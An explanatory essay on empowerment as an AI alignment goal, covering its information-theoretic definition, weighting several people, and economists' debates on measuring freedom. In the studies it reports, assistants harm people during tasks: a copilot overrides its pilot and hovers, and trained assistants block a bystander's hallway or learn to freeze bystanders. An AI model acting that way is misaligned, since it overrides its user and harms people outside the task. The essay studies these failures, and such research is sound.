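# Weighing Several People's Empowerment: Whether It Brings Contested Value Judgements Back into AI Alignment

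## What empowerment measures and why it seemed to avoid choosing values

Empowerment measures how much a person's actions can influence what happens later. Researchers working on simulated organisms introduced it in 2005, and others have since proposed it as a goal for robots and AI assistants. An assistant with this goal acts to increase the outcomes that the people it serves can bring about, and lets them choose which to pursue. The proposal is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people would want, and much of its appeal is that nobody has to tell the assistant what is good for anyone. But when an assistant affects several people, one person's options often limit another's. The assistant then needs a rule for weighing them, and that rule may bring back the disputes over values that supporters hoped to avoid.

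### The problem of specifying values

A system that learns by trial and error needs a definition of success, usually a reward function (or utility function), which assigns a number to each situation so that the system can aim for higher numbers. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) starts from the complaint that designers have to write and adjust such functions case by case. This is mostly a nuisance for a robot in a maze, but it is a much harder problem for an assistant that works among people, because the numbers have to reflect what those people care about and a capable system that pursues slightly wrong numbers can do real damage.

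Designers can instead have the system work out the numbers. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system watches what a person does and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour makes sense. This inference is fragile because, as Myers and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, people may pursue their goals badly, not know what their goals are, or change them.

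*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates how an assistant can fail by misjudging a person's goal. A robot operates four doors, and it wrongly concludes that a person who wants to go through door C is heading for door B. A robot that tried to widen the person's choices would open both B and C. Opening door A would add nothing, because the person does not fit through it, and neither would opening door D, because it leads to the same place as C. The robot can work this out from the building's layout and the person's size. Such assistance is goal-agnostic, meaning that the assistant helps without knowing or guessing what the person wants.

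### Counting options in bits

To turn "widening someone's choices" into a number, Klyubin and colleagues borrowed from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable lines. They treated the world as the line, a person's action as the message sent, and the state of the world some time later as the message received. A lot of information gets through if different actions reliably produce different states, and none does if the state comes out the same whatever the person does.

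Two definitions make this exact. Write A for the person's action (or sequence of actions) and S for the later state. The mutual information between them is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The first term is the uncertainty about the later state before anyone knows which action the person took. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The difference is what the action determines. Empowerment is the channel capacity, which is the largest value that mutual information can reach over all the ways in which the person might mix their actions:

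E = max I(A; S), over all probability distributions of A.

In the simplest case, a person faces a panel of buttons that all open the same door. The outcome is certain before the person presses anything, so both terms are zero and the person has 0 bits of empowerment. Adding more such buttons changes nothing. Klyubin and colleagues make the same point with an agent that has a hundred actions but always perceives the same result, and so has no control over the world.

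Now suppose that one button reliably opens the left door and another the right. If the person presses each half the time, the outcome is as uncertain as a coin toss, H(S) = 1, and knowing which button was pressed removes that uncertainty, H(S | A) = 0, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the person pressed the left-door button nine times in ten, the mutual information would be only about 0.47 bits. Their empowerment would still be 1 bit, because it is defined as the maximum over all the ways they could choose between the buttons, however they usually choose.

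With four buttons for four doors, pressing each button with equal probability gives H(S) = 2. Knowing the button again leaves no uncertainty about the outcome, so the person has 2 bits of empowerment. In general, a person who can reliably bring about any one of k outcomes has log₂ k bits, so doubling the number of options adds one bit.

Empowerment depends on how reliably actions produce their outcomes, as well as on how many outcomes are possible. If each of the two buttons opens its own door nine times in ten and the other door once in ten, the person's empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.53. If both buttons open a door at random, it falls to zero, even though either door may still open.

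Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for an agent that moves one cell at a time on an endless square grid. After n steps the agent can be in any of 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, for one step and log₂ 61, or about 5.9 bits, for five. They then put a box in one cell. When the agent could not move the box, standing next to it slightly lowered empowerment, because the box blocked some paths. When the agent could push the box, being near it raised five-step empowerment to as much as 7.8 bits, because the same final cell now counted once for each place the box might have ended up. That gain vanished when the agent could no longer perceive the box's position. Empowerment therefore depends on the horizon, meaning the number of steps considered, and on which differences between outcomes the agent can perceive, but not on whether any of the cells is a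 good place to be.

### From simulated organisms to assistants

Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment while looking for a simple, general drive that could help an organism survive before it had any particular task. They summed up this drive as keeping one's options open, everything else being equal. The agent in their experiments considered only its own options.

Under Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, a robot must not injure people, must obey them and must protect itself. Laws written in words need interpretation, and even human courts argue over what counts as harm. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) sought similar behaviour without such laws by having a robot maximise a human's empowerment. Death reduces a person's empowerment to zero because a dead person can do nothing, so the robot has reason to keep the person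 alive even without a rule against killing. In one of their simulations, a laser beam blocks the human's way but doesn't harm the robot. The human's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam so that the human can pass.

Salge and Polani did not present this as a complete ethics for robots, and they said that a designer still has choices to make. They called the time horizon the central free parameter. A less obvious choice is which sensors to model, which determines which of the human's capacities the robot will protect. They also noted that control over a shared part of the world is a limited resource, which matters a good deal when there is more than one party, because one agent's full control leaves the other with none.

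Du and colleagues built the first assistant on this principle to work with real users. They first tested the idea in a simulated grid, where a simulated human was surrounded by four heavy blocks that only the assistant could move. An assistant that inferred the human's goal from two candidates always succeeded if the true goal was one of them, and the human arrived in 2.6 steps on average. Success fell to 55% when the true goal was not one of the two, and to 50% when every cell was a candidate. In the failures, the assistant had usually put a block on the goal, and the human waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further clue. The empowerment assistant always succeeded but took longer, at 4.8 steps. In a second experiment, 20 people played a spacecraft landing game with a computer copilot. They landed 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one that was also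 rewarded for increasing a rough proxy for empowerment.

The same study found that giving the bonus too much weight made the copilot override the pilot and hover, because landing gives up every available landing site but one.

Myers and colleagues made the method work in larger environments by training neural networks to estimate how much a person's actions reveal about future states. They replaced the maximum in the definition with the mutual information under the person's actual behaviour, which is easier to estimate. In a cramped kitchen in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, their assistant helped a simulated human partner score 91, compared with 39 for an assistant that inferred rewards and 69 for one that moved at random. They also proved that, for a long enough horizon, the square root of empowerment is at most a constant times the person's average reward, so raising empowerment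 raises a lower bound on that average. The proof assumes that every state is reachable and that the person's possible reward functions are spread evenly over all those that could be written down. The bound therefore applies to an average over possible goals and doesn't guarantee a particular person any level of reward.

Later work has applied the idea to language models and more open-ended worlds. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant trained only on text that people had already written. The method finds the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a high enough probability, and trains the assistant to write that much and then stop. Predictable text involves few of the programmer's own choices, so the assistant writes the boilerplate and hands back control when a design decision comes up. It has to predict what the programmer will type next,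 but it doesn't need to know why. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) returns to agents that maximise their own empowerment and trains them in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. The agents learned to make tools and to build houses at night when enemies appear. To get these results, the researchers counted only an agent's control over its inventory. If they had also counted control over its health and hunger, the ability to make itself less healthy would have counted as empowerment.

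### The case that this avoids choosing values

Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* makes the boldest version of the claim, that a safe AI can do without a detailed model of human values as long as it empowers people. The argument rests on instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that nearly any final goal gives an agent reason to seek the same means, such as knowledge, health, wealth and influence. Cannell argues that at least one of four statements must be true: instrumental convergence fails in realistic environments; approximate empowerment is no use as a drive for a general AI; such an AI will not learn models of itself and others; or the difference between a selfish AI and an altruistic one comes down to whose empowerment it maximises. Cannell finds the first three hard to believe and so accepts the fourth.

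Cannell also argues from the risk of getting values wrong. Cannell thinks the human values that differ most from empowerment are also the most likely to change over time, so an AI with those values built in might lock in something people would later have dropped. The "almost" in the essay's title allows for short-term wants. Cannell accepted in discussion that an agent that cared only about people's empowerment would never give up options for a pleasure such as an expensive meal, and suggested that people's short-term wants are easier to model than the rest of what they want.

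Sam Brown arrived at a similar idea from a worry about paternalism in *Questions about Value Lock-in, Paternalism, and Empowerment*, an essay dated 16 November 2022 and listed on the EA Forum. Any assistant that interprets a request must sometimes decide that the person meant, or ought to have meant, something else, and a powerful system could make such corrections permanent. Brown therefore looked for ways to "un-ask" the question of human values and to help without taking a strong position on what is good. Brown was less confident than Cannell that this can succeed, and called the attempt to be neutral about values "kind of paradoxical", because protecting meaningful choice requires some view of which choices are meaningful. Brown also left open whose empowerment an assistant should maximise when it helps people with conflicting interests.

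The argument for empowerment starts from the fact that people disagree about which outcomes are good. An assistant that acts on one view imposes it on everyone who holds another. But nearly everyone would rather have more options than fewer, because options are useful for almost any goal. The number of options a person has is a matter of fact that depends on how actions lead to outcomes, and an assistant can estimate it. On this argument, the assistant can therefore be useful to people with opposed values without its designers taking a side.

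For a single person this is a serious argument, though it has gaps. People often want to give up options. Myers and colleagues mention a couple who decide to have a child and can then travel to far fewer places on holiday, and nobody would want an assistant that got in their way. The gap is deeper with several people, because instrumental convergence gives each person a reason to want more options for themselves but no reason to accept fewer so that someone else can have more. When options are scarce, everyone wanting them causes conflict, and agreeing that options are valuable doesn't settle who should get them.

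A contested value judgement is a choice about what matters on which informed, reasonable people disagree and which no measurement settles. Many choices in building an assistant are technical, such as how many possible futures to sample when estimating channel capacity, and we can use more data or computing power to find out which answer is closer to the truth. Other choices concern what matters but divide hardly anyone. If one policy gives everybody more options than another and nothing else is at stake, few people would object to preferring it. One test for whether a contested value judgement has come back is to imagine two designers who agree on every fact, including how many bits of empowerment each person would have under every policy. If they could still build assistants that treat people differently, because they disagree about what matters, then a contested value judgement has come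 back. It might be much smaller than a full account of the good life, so its size needs examining as well as its presence.

### Two people and three policies

A small example shows where such designers might disagree. An assistant serves two people, Ana and Ben, and has to choose one of three policies. Each policy leaves each of them with a certain number of options, meaning outcomes that the person can reliably bring about by acting. To keep the arithmetic simple, we take as given which outcomes count and how far ahead to look.

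| Policy | Ana's options | Ben's options | Ana's empowerment | Ben's empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 1 | 5 bits | 0 bits |
| B | 16 | 4 | 4 bits | 2 bits |
| C | 6 | 6 | about 2.6 bits | about 2.6 bits |

If the assistant served only Ana, it would choose A. If it served only Ben, it would choose C and avoid A, which leaves him with the same outcome whatever he does. In neither case would it need to know what Ana or Ben wants. When the assistant serves both, the measure no longer picks a policy, because every switch between policies raises one person's empowerment and lowers the other's. Going from A to B, Ana loses one bit and Ben gains two. Going from B to C, she loses about 1.4 bits and he gains about 0.6. Channel capacity supplies these figures, but its definition doesn't determine how much of a loss to Ana a gain to Ben can justify. The designer has to supply a further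 rule for ranking the policies from the two numbers.

The most fully developed attempt to supply one comes from Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops a proposal they first made in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). They build the assistant's objective in layers. For each goal a person might have, they estimate how well the person could attain it. They combine these estimates across goals into one person's power, then across people into a figure for a single moment, then across moments, and finally across the ways an uncertain future might unfold. The assistant never forms a belief about what anyone wants, but it needs a model of how people would behave if they had a given goal. Heitzig and Potham's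 measure of individual power differs from channel capacity because it refers to goals, but a person who can choose among k goals with certainty again has log₂ k bits, so the figures for Ana and Ben stay the same if each option counts as one goal. Their working hypothesis is that a completely goal-agnostic objective is enough to make an AI system useful as well as safe. At each layer they list the properties they want and prove which formulas have them. If several formulas qualify, they choose one and give their reasons, so a reader can see which parts of the objective follow from stated principles and which parts Heitzig and Potham chose.

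## What happens to bystanders when an assistant empowers one person

A designer who doesn't want to weigh Ana's options against Ben's could build an assistant that serves only Ana. This seems to avoid the need for a rule, but it is itself a rule. Suppose that an assistant ranks policies by

w_A × (Ana's empowerment) + w_B × (Ben's empowerment),

where the two weights set how much a bit counts for each person. Serving only Ana means setting w_A to 1 and w_B to 0. The assistant then chooses policy A, which leaves Ben with one option. If the designer raised Ben's weight above one half, the assistant would prefer policy B, because the two bits he gains would count for more than the one bit she loses. Nothing about the policies themselves would have changed. Two designers could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether Ben's weight should be zero.

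A weight of zero is also extreme, because the assistant will then accept any loss to Ben for even the smallest gain to Ana. When two policies are equally good for Ana, the assistant has no reason to choose the one that is better for Ben.

*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) puts such weights into an agent's reward and calls them caring coefficients. It applies them to other people's expected rewards rather than to their empowerment, but a coefficient of zero still makes the agent ignore its effect on that person. The group's later paper, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), illustrates this with an agent and two people, Alice and Bob, who all want to reach an exit. Each of them loses one point per step, and Alice loses 20 points if anyone walks on her flowers. When Alice's coefficient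 is 0, the agent takes the shortest path, through her garden. When it is 1, the agent walks around the garden. When it is 10, the agent gives up 50 points to build a fence, because the 20 points Alice would lose if Bob crossed the garden now count as 200. Bob then has to take the longer path too, so he loses points because of Alice's higher weight.

Companies that deploy assistants generally intend them to give other people some weight. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's guidance for its assistant, Claude, which compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect others. Under this guidance, the weight of a possible harm depends partly on how many people it affects and whether they consented. Research on empowerment has mostly lacked a term for effects on other people. Heitzig and Potham point out that the work based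 on channel capacity doesn't account for aggregation across several people. For example, the landing copilot and the Overcooked assistant were each designed to empower one person.

### Testing the effect in small simulated worlds

The gap matters in caregiving, where an assistant might aim to increase a person's general autonomy instead of helping with one task. In *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) noted that such an assistant often works among family members and other caregivers, and showed that maximising one person's empowerment can reduce someone else's. They and Zhang examined how often this happens in a longer study, first posted in November 2025 and later revised.

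The researchers built Disempower-Grid for that study. It is a collection of simulated worlds, each a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. Each world contains a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each have a goal cell and earn a reward for reaching it, and neither's reward depends on the other's. Both follow a fixed route-planning algorithm. The assistant learns by trial and error to maximise whatever objective the researchers give it.

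The researchers tested the assistant at four levels of capability and generated 100 layouts for each. At the first two levels, the assistant occupies a cell and can move only the boxes next to it. It can push and pull boxes at one of these levels, but at the other it can only push, so some of its moves are irreversible. At the third level, it has no body and can move any box in the grid to a neighbouring free cell. At the fourth, it can also freeze the bystander for a few steps.

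They estimated empowerment three steps ahead. For each action open to a person, they simulated many short runs in which the person took that action first and everyone then moved at random, and recorded where the person ended up. The estimate is the mutual information between the first action and the final cell, with every first action equally likely. This is simpler than the channel capacity of a three-step plan and can't exceed it, because the person chooses only the first move. It also counts only the person's own position, so being able to push a box somewhere useful doesn't count unless it changes where the person can stand.

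Bystander disempowerment occurs when the assistant raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's, compared with a reference assistant, which here acts at random. For example, in one of the researchers' hand-designed layouts, the user starts trapped in a corner and the bystander needs to get out of a narrow hallway. The assistant learns to push a box to the right, which raises the user's empowerment but blocks the hallway, and it never pulls the box back, although it could.

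The user would have gained just as much if the assistant had moved aside without pushing the box, so the bystander's loss did not benefit the user. Any positive weight on the bystander would have given the assistant a reason to leave the hallway open. Few people would object to a weight that only settles ties, but disagreement is likely when helping the bystander leaves the user worse off.

The researchers also proved a theorem about when the assistant disempowers the bystander. It concerns trade-off actions, which raise the user's empowerment by at least a set amount and lower the bystander's by at least another. For each situation, they calculate how much more often the assistant takes these actions than the reference assistant does. They then add up these differences over all situations, giving more weight to those the assistant reaches often and early. If the total is large enough, the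 bystander ends up with less empowerment than under the reference assistant.

Trade-off actions harm the bystander by definition, so an assistant that takes more of them will leave the bystander worse off unless its other actions make up for it. The theorem makes this condition precise, but it doesn't show how often an assistant that maximises one person's empowerment will meet it. That depends on the layout and the assistant's abilities, so the researchers had to measure it.

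### How often bystanders lose options

The researchers compared empowerment with goal inference. They rewarded the comparison assistant for making the user more likely to reach their goal. They let it observe the goal, so mistaken guesses about what the user wanted can't explain its results. The table gives the share of layouts in which each assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Goal inference |
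|---|---|---|
| Occupies a cell and moves boxes next to it (two levels) | 43% and 56% | 49% and 61% |
| Has no body and moves any box | 31% | 58% |
| Moves any box and can freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Bystanders lost options in a large share of layouts under both objectives, but the share was higher under goal inference at every level. With 100 layouts per level, the gaps of five and six points in the first row could easily be chance, but the gaps of 27 and 69 points in the other two rows are much too large for that.

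The gap is largest when the assistant can freeze bystanders. Frozen bystanders have no empowerment, because they stay in the same cell whatever they try to do. An assistant whose goal is to get the user to a particular cell can gain from freezing a bystander who might otherwise move into the user's path. An assistant that maximises the user's empowerment gains only if freezing the bystander gives the user more control over where they will be three steps later. Freezing often has no effect on that control, and a bystander frozen next to the user is an obstacle.

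This protection is accidental, though, and it can fail. In an earlier experiment with a hand-designed layout, an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment learned to freeze the bystander, and did so more often as training went on. The objective contained no term for the bystander, so the assistant had no incentive to avoid freezing them once it helped the user.

Greater capability didn't always mean more harm. Under the empowerment objective, rates of harm were lower for the two assistants without bodies than for the two with them. An assistant without a body can't stand in anyone's way, and one that can move any box has more ways to free the user without blocking someone else. On such a small grid, a bystander is also likely to share the space around the user, so keeping that space open may help them both. An assistant whose objective covers only one destination has less reason to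 keep other routes clear.

These results count in favour of empowerment as a goal for single-user assistants, since the main alternative harmed bystanders at least as often and sometimes far more. They also show that the weighting problem doesn't come from being goal-agnostic, because knowing one person's values better doesn't settle how much an assistant should care about somebody else. The comparison assistant knew what its user wanted and still disempowered the bystander in nearly every layout once it could freeze people.

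### What simulated people can and cannot show

The layouts were designed to look for conflict, which is sensible but makes conflict more likely than it would be in a random room. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often assistants will disempower people in homes or offices. The program that generated the layouts looked for starting cells where boxes could trap the user. It placed boxes around the user, kept the others off the bystander's shortest path, and rejected any layout in which the bystander couldn't reach their goal. As a result, the user had a lot to gain from the assistant's help, and the bystander started with a clear route they could lose.

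Small grids are still useful for isolating a cause. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes such worlds as highly abstract, but argues that their simplicity makes learning easy and limits the other factors that might explain a result. In Disempower-Grid, the researchers could change the assistant's objective while keeping the same kinds of walls, boxes and people. The 2017 paper also treats gridworlds as minimal safety checks, because an algorithm that behaves unsafely in a very simple world is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one. The failures in Disempower-Grid are therefore more informative than the successes. The failures refute the idea that maximising one person's empowerment is harmless to others by design, but a low rate of disempowerment on a grid would be weak evidence that an assistant is safe in a hospital ward.

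The people in these worlds are also much simpler than real ones. A real bystander could ask the assistant to move the box, complain to the user, or switch the assistant off. Real people might also give up without saying anything, or need something that no map of positions includes, such as quiet. Even much richer simulations can mislead. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models simulating users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more uniform and more cooperative, and they pushed back less often when an interaction went wrong, which could change how often the AI agent succeeded. Simulated bystanders who never object may make disempowerment look more common than it would be, because they never interrupt it, and may also hide some of its costs, such as resentment.

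Tests with real people have mostly measured effects on the user. In an 18-person study, participants preferred the coding assistant from *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* to a strong alternative 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions more often. This is good evidence that an empowerment assistant can help its user, but the study didn't measure effects on other people who might depend on the code, such as a colleague who has to maintain it.

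Evidence from language-model assistants shows that tools built around one user regularly affect other people. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies and found 118 separate risks, 94 of them supported by the studies' own empirical evidence. Some assistants mistook a nearby speaker for the user, and others disclosed one person's private information to another. These harms differ from losing options, although a person whose secrets have leaked may well lose some. A shared home assistant that controls the heating for people who like different temperatures is closer to the hallway example, since one person's control over the thermostat limits everyone else's.

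In the review, Chen and colleagues recorded 123 instances of involvement. Only 23 concerned people who neither used an assistant nor communicated through one, such as those whose voices a device picked up or whose details were in someone else's email. This may be partly because such people are harder to study. A company can survey its users but often has no way to contact the people around them.

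### Giving the bystander equal weight

The obvious remedy is to give the bystander a weight above zero. The Disempower-Grid paper tests this with a joint objective, in which the assistant maximises the user's empowerment plus the bystander's, each with a weight of one. It traces the idea to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020), which used a different measure. Van der Heiden and colleagues calculated how much everyone's combined actions could influence the next state, as if the group were a single agent. They were training agents that shared one reward, so it didn't matter which agent had the influence. The sum in Disempower-Grid has a separate term for each person, so a designer can weight each person differently.

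The researchers made 110 versions of one map by moving the goals and a key that people had to pick up first. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, which stopped the assistant from pushing the box there. This 96% rate is far higher than the rates that empowerment produced in the varied layouts, so the frequency depends heavily on the map. Disempowerment also persisted when the two people had different goals, because the conflict came from the shared space.

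The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no statistically significant difference in the rest. The gains were small, averaging about 2% above the level under a random assistant. The comparison with the user-only assistant matters more, because that assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment below its starting level and equal weights largely removed that harm.

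Across the 106 layouts, the user's reward was lower and the bystander's was higher when the assistant had the joint objective than when it served only the user. The user's empowerment also grew less. In the original layout, both people still did better than they would have with a random assistant.

The 2025 conference abstract described extensions of empowerment that would help one person without harming another. The assistant can do this in the hallway by leaving the box alone, but the lower rewards under the joint objective show that a weight of one does more than break ties. The assistant will give up one bit of the user's empowerment whenever the bystander gains more than one bit. A user who needs the assistant's help to leave a room might reasonably object to that trade, and a neighbour who would otherwise be shut in might reasonably object if the assistant didn't make it.

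A defender of the user-only assistant can reasonably argue that the user should get more weight because lawyers and carers are also expected to put one person first. But lawyers and carers have duties to other people too, so the comparison doesn't establish that everyone else should get no weight. The definition of empowerment doesn't imply equal weight either. The researchers acknowledge that there is "no ground truth as to who to prioritize", and that whether the user's loss is acceptable depends on whose interests the assistant ought to serve. Their experiment can measure what the user loses when the bystander's weight rises from zero to one, but a designer still has to decide whether the bystander's gain justifies that loss.

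## Which options count

Suppose a person has a whole apple but no knife, and an assistant could cut the apple into eighths. If we list outcomes by how many pieces the person takes, cutting raises the number of options from two (the apple or nothing) to nine (anything from no pieces to eight), and the person's empowerment rises from 1 bit to about 3.2 bits. If we list outcomes by whether the person gets a whole apple, cutting lowers the number of options from two to one, and empowerment falls from 1 bit to zero. Both lists describe the situation correctly, but whether an assistant that maximises empowerment cuts the apple depends on which list it uses.

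In the example of Ana and Ben, the list of options was already given. In practice, somebody has to decide which differences between outcomes make them count as separate options, and that decision can change which policy the assistant chooses.

### Splitting options

An assistant that helps whoever has fewer options chooses policy C, where both people have six, because the worse-off person has only four under B and one under A. Now suppose that Ben's options are outings, and that someone refines the description to record whether he goes in the morning or the afternoon. He could always choose the time, so nothing in his life has changed, but each of his options now counts as two. He has eight options under B and twelve under C. Ana still has only six under C, so the assistant switches to B, where the smaller number is eight.

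A rule that adds up bits ranks the policies the same way after this change, because splitting each of Ben's options in two adds exactly one bit to his empowerment, and so to the total, under every policy. Policy B has the highest total both before the split (6 bits) and after it (7 bits).

But adding up bits fails when the finer description applies to some policies and not to others. Suppose policy C lets Ana and Ben use a workshop, and the description records whether they paint what they make red or blue. Outcomes under A and B may vary in equally trivial ways that nobody recorded. Counting colour, Ana and Ben have 12 options each under C, or 7.17 bits in total, which is more than B's 6.

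| | Original list | Ben's options split in two | Only the options under C split in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A (Ana, Ben) | 32, 1 | 32, 2 | 32, 1 |
| Policy B (Ana, Ben) | 16, 4 | 16, 8 | 16, 4 |
| Policy C (Ana, Ben) | 6, 6 | 6, 12 | 12, 12 |
| Choice when helping whoever has fewer options | C | B | C |
| Choice when adding up bits | B | B | C |

A finer description adds options only if the person controls the details it adds. Dividing Ben's outings by whether it rains leaves his empowerment the same, because he can't choose the weather. But people control a huge number of small details, such as which foot they put forward first, and a list could include any of them. A designer might try to describe everyone's outcomes equally finely, but that requires a way to tell whether a morning outing and an afternoon outing differ as much as a red bowl and a blue one.

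### What counting takes for granted

Economists met this problem when they tried to measure freedom of choice. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to rank menus of options by how much freedom they offer. They proposed three conditions, all of which sound reasonable:

- Any two menus with a single option offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
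- A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that the only ranking that meets all three conditions is by number of options. The main steps of the proof can be shown with four options, a, b, c and d. The first condition makes a alone equal to c alone, so by the third condition a and b together equal c and b together. In the same way, b alone equals d alone, so b and c together equal d and c together. Any two menus of two options are therefore equal, and the same steps work for longer menus. The second condition makes a and b together better than a alone, so by the third condition a, b and c together are better than a and c. Longer menus therefore always rank above shorter ones.

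Pattanaik and Xu called the result a "naive principle". According to van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, they regarded it as a sort of impossibility theorem, meaning that at least one of the three conditions must be dropped because counting is too crude. In their example, a train alone and a blue car alone offer equal freedom, so if we add a red car to each, choosing between the train and the red car offers no more freedom than choosing between the blue car and the red car.

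They blamed the third condition, because it ignores how similar a new option is to those already on the menu. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster 2010) traces the problem to the first condition, which treats single options as interchangeable and so leaves only their number to compare. Foster weakens the other two conditions so that an extra option may leave freedom unchanged. The surviving rankings still depend only on the number of options, although some ignore options beyond a certain number and one treats all menus as equal.

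The obvious repair is to measure how different the options are, but this is hard to do consistently. Van Hees replaces the third condition with one that takes account of distance. If two menus offer equal freedom and we add the same option to both, the menu further from the new option should gain more. Suppose the options are holidays of one, two, three and four weeks, and we measure the distance from a menu to a new option by the closest option already on the menu. The menus {1} and {4} offer equal freedom. Adding three weeks helps {1} more, so {1, 3} offers more freedom than {3, 4}. Adding two weeks then leaves the ranking unchanged, because it is one week from the closest option on either menu, so {1, 2, 3} offers more freedom than {2, 3, 4}. But if we add two weeks first and three weeks second, the same reasoning ranks {2, 3, 4} above {1, 2, 3}. Measuring from the furthest option also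 leads to a contradiction.

Other repairs have strange results. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed counting groups of similar options, but van Hees objects that a blue train and a red bus would then offer as much choice as a blue train and a glass of red wine. Another proposal ranks menus by the distance between their two most different options. On that ranking, a law that lets people express only the two most extreme political opinions gives as much freedom of speech as one that also permits everything in between.

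### What happens when preferences come in

Foster sorts measures of freedom by what they assume about a person's preferences. With no information about preferences, we can only count options. Foster calls this profoundly arbitrary, though hard to improve on if we know nothing else.

If we know exactly what the person prefers, a menu is as valuable as its best option. Splitting then does no harm, because a second version of an option the person would never choose adds nothing. But the assistant has to know what the person wants, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary, and every option except the best one loses its value. Another problem is that people's preferences can adapt to their circumstances. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, describes a man who would rather be a doctor than a farmer until the government bans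 medical schools, and who then comes to prefer farming. Judged by his new preferences, the ban has not reduced his freedom. Costella thinks a measure can avoid this result if it uses preferences to judge how much a choice lets people express themselves.

In Foster's remaining case, the person might have any of several preferences. Jill, a new graduate, isn't sure whether she would rather teach or be an engineer, so having both jobs open to her is worth more than having only one. On this approach, one menu offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's under every preference she might turn out to have. This rule can rank menus even when the possible preferences are directly opposed. Someone who wants a film with as much dancing as possible on some nights, and as much fighting as possible on others, is better off choosing between the two extreme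 films than between two in the middle.

This approach also gives a principled way to decide when to split one option into two. Morning and afternoon outings count as two options for Ben only if he might care about the time of day. But someone has to decide which preferences he might have. If an assistant allows every logically possible preference, it can rank one menu above another only if the first contains everything on the second, so it can't rank most menus. Ben's six options under policy C don't beat his single option under A unless that option is one of the six, because the option under A might be the only thing he wants. To compare the two menus anyway, the assistant could give each preference a probability and work out how well Ben would do on average. Foster notes that this can lead back to counting options if every preference is equally likely.

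Ruling out some preferences gives more sensible results. Foster adapts an example from the economist Amartya Sen in which one menu contains a great, a terrific and a wonderful option, and another contains a bad, an awful and a dismal one. The menus are the same length, but the first offers more freedom if every preference we allow ranks all of its options above all of the second menu's. Several economists therefore propose using only preferences that a person could reasonably hold. As Costella explains, an agreed definition of "reasonable" is hard to find, and deriving reasonable preferences from a person's own deeper values requires knowing those values.

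Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, count only essential options, those whose removal would reduce freedom. On one reading, an option is essential if it is best under at least one possible preference. To compare two menus, they combine them and count how many of the essential options come from each. The resulting ranking can be cyclic. Suppose x is so good that y, z and w add nothing once it is available, while u and v remain worth having. Then {y, z, w} beats {u, v} by three to two, {u, v} beats {x} by two to one, and {x} beats {y, z, w} by one to zero. An assistant choosing among three policies that offered these menus would have no best choice.

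### Measuring freedom without values

Ian Carter, a political philosopher, argues that we can measure freedom without asking what anybody values. In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), Carter measures the physical extent of the actions open to a person, roughly how much space, time and matter those actions involve. Splitting the same actions into finer descriptions doesn't increase their total extent, so it doesn't make the person count as freer.

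Carter's reason for leaving values out resembles the case for empowerment. Freedom has what Carter calls non-specific value, meaning it is worth having apart from the particular things it allows people to do. Carter objects that a measure which gives extra credit to valuable options measures the value of those particular things instead.

Charles Taylor had defended the opposite view in a 1979 essay, *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty*. He argued that we can't say how serious a restriction is without saying how much the restricted activity matters. He compared Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion. London's traffic lights stopped people far more often than the ban stopped Albanians from worshipping, but hardly anyone would conclude that Albanians were freer.

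Both sides accept that, other things being equal, more varied options give people more freedom. They disagree about whether we can recognise variety without relying on values. Carter holds that a second, nearly identical option adds only a little freedom, because it adds little that is physically new. But physical difference can be a poor guide to the differences people care about. Which box someone marks on a ballot can matter more to them than which way they push a boulder, even though the ballot choice moves only a pencil by a few centimetres and the boulder choice moves a tonne of rock. A defender of the physical measure can reply that votes have large physical effects later on. That would explain why the ballot choice counts for more than the pencil's movement, but many large physical effects matter to nobody, and a purely physical measure has to count them as well.

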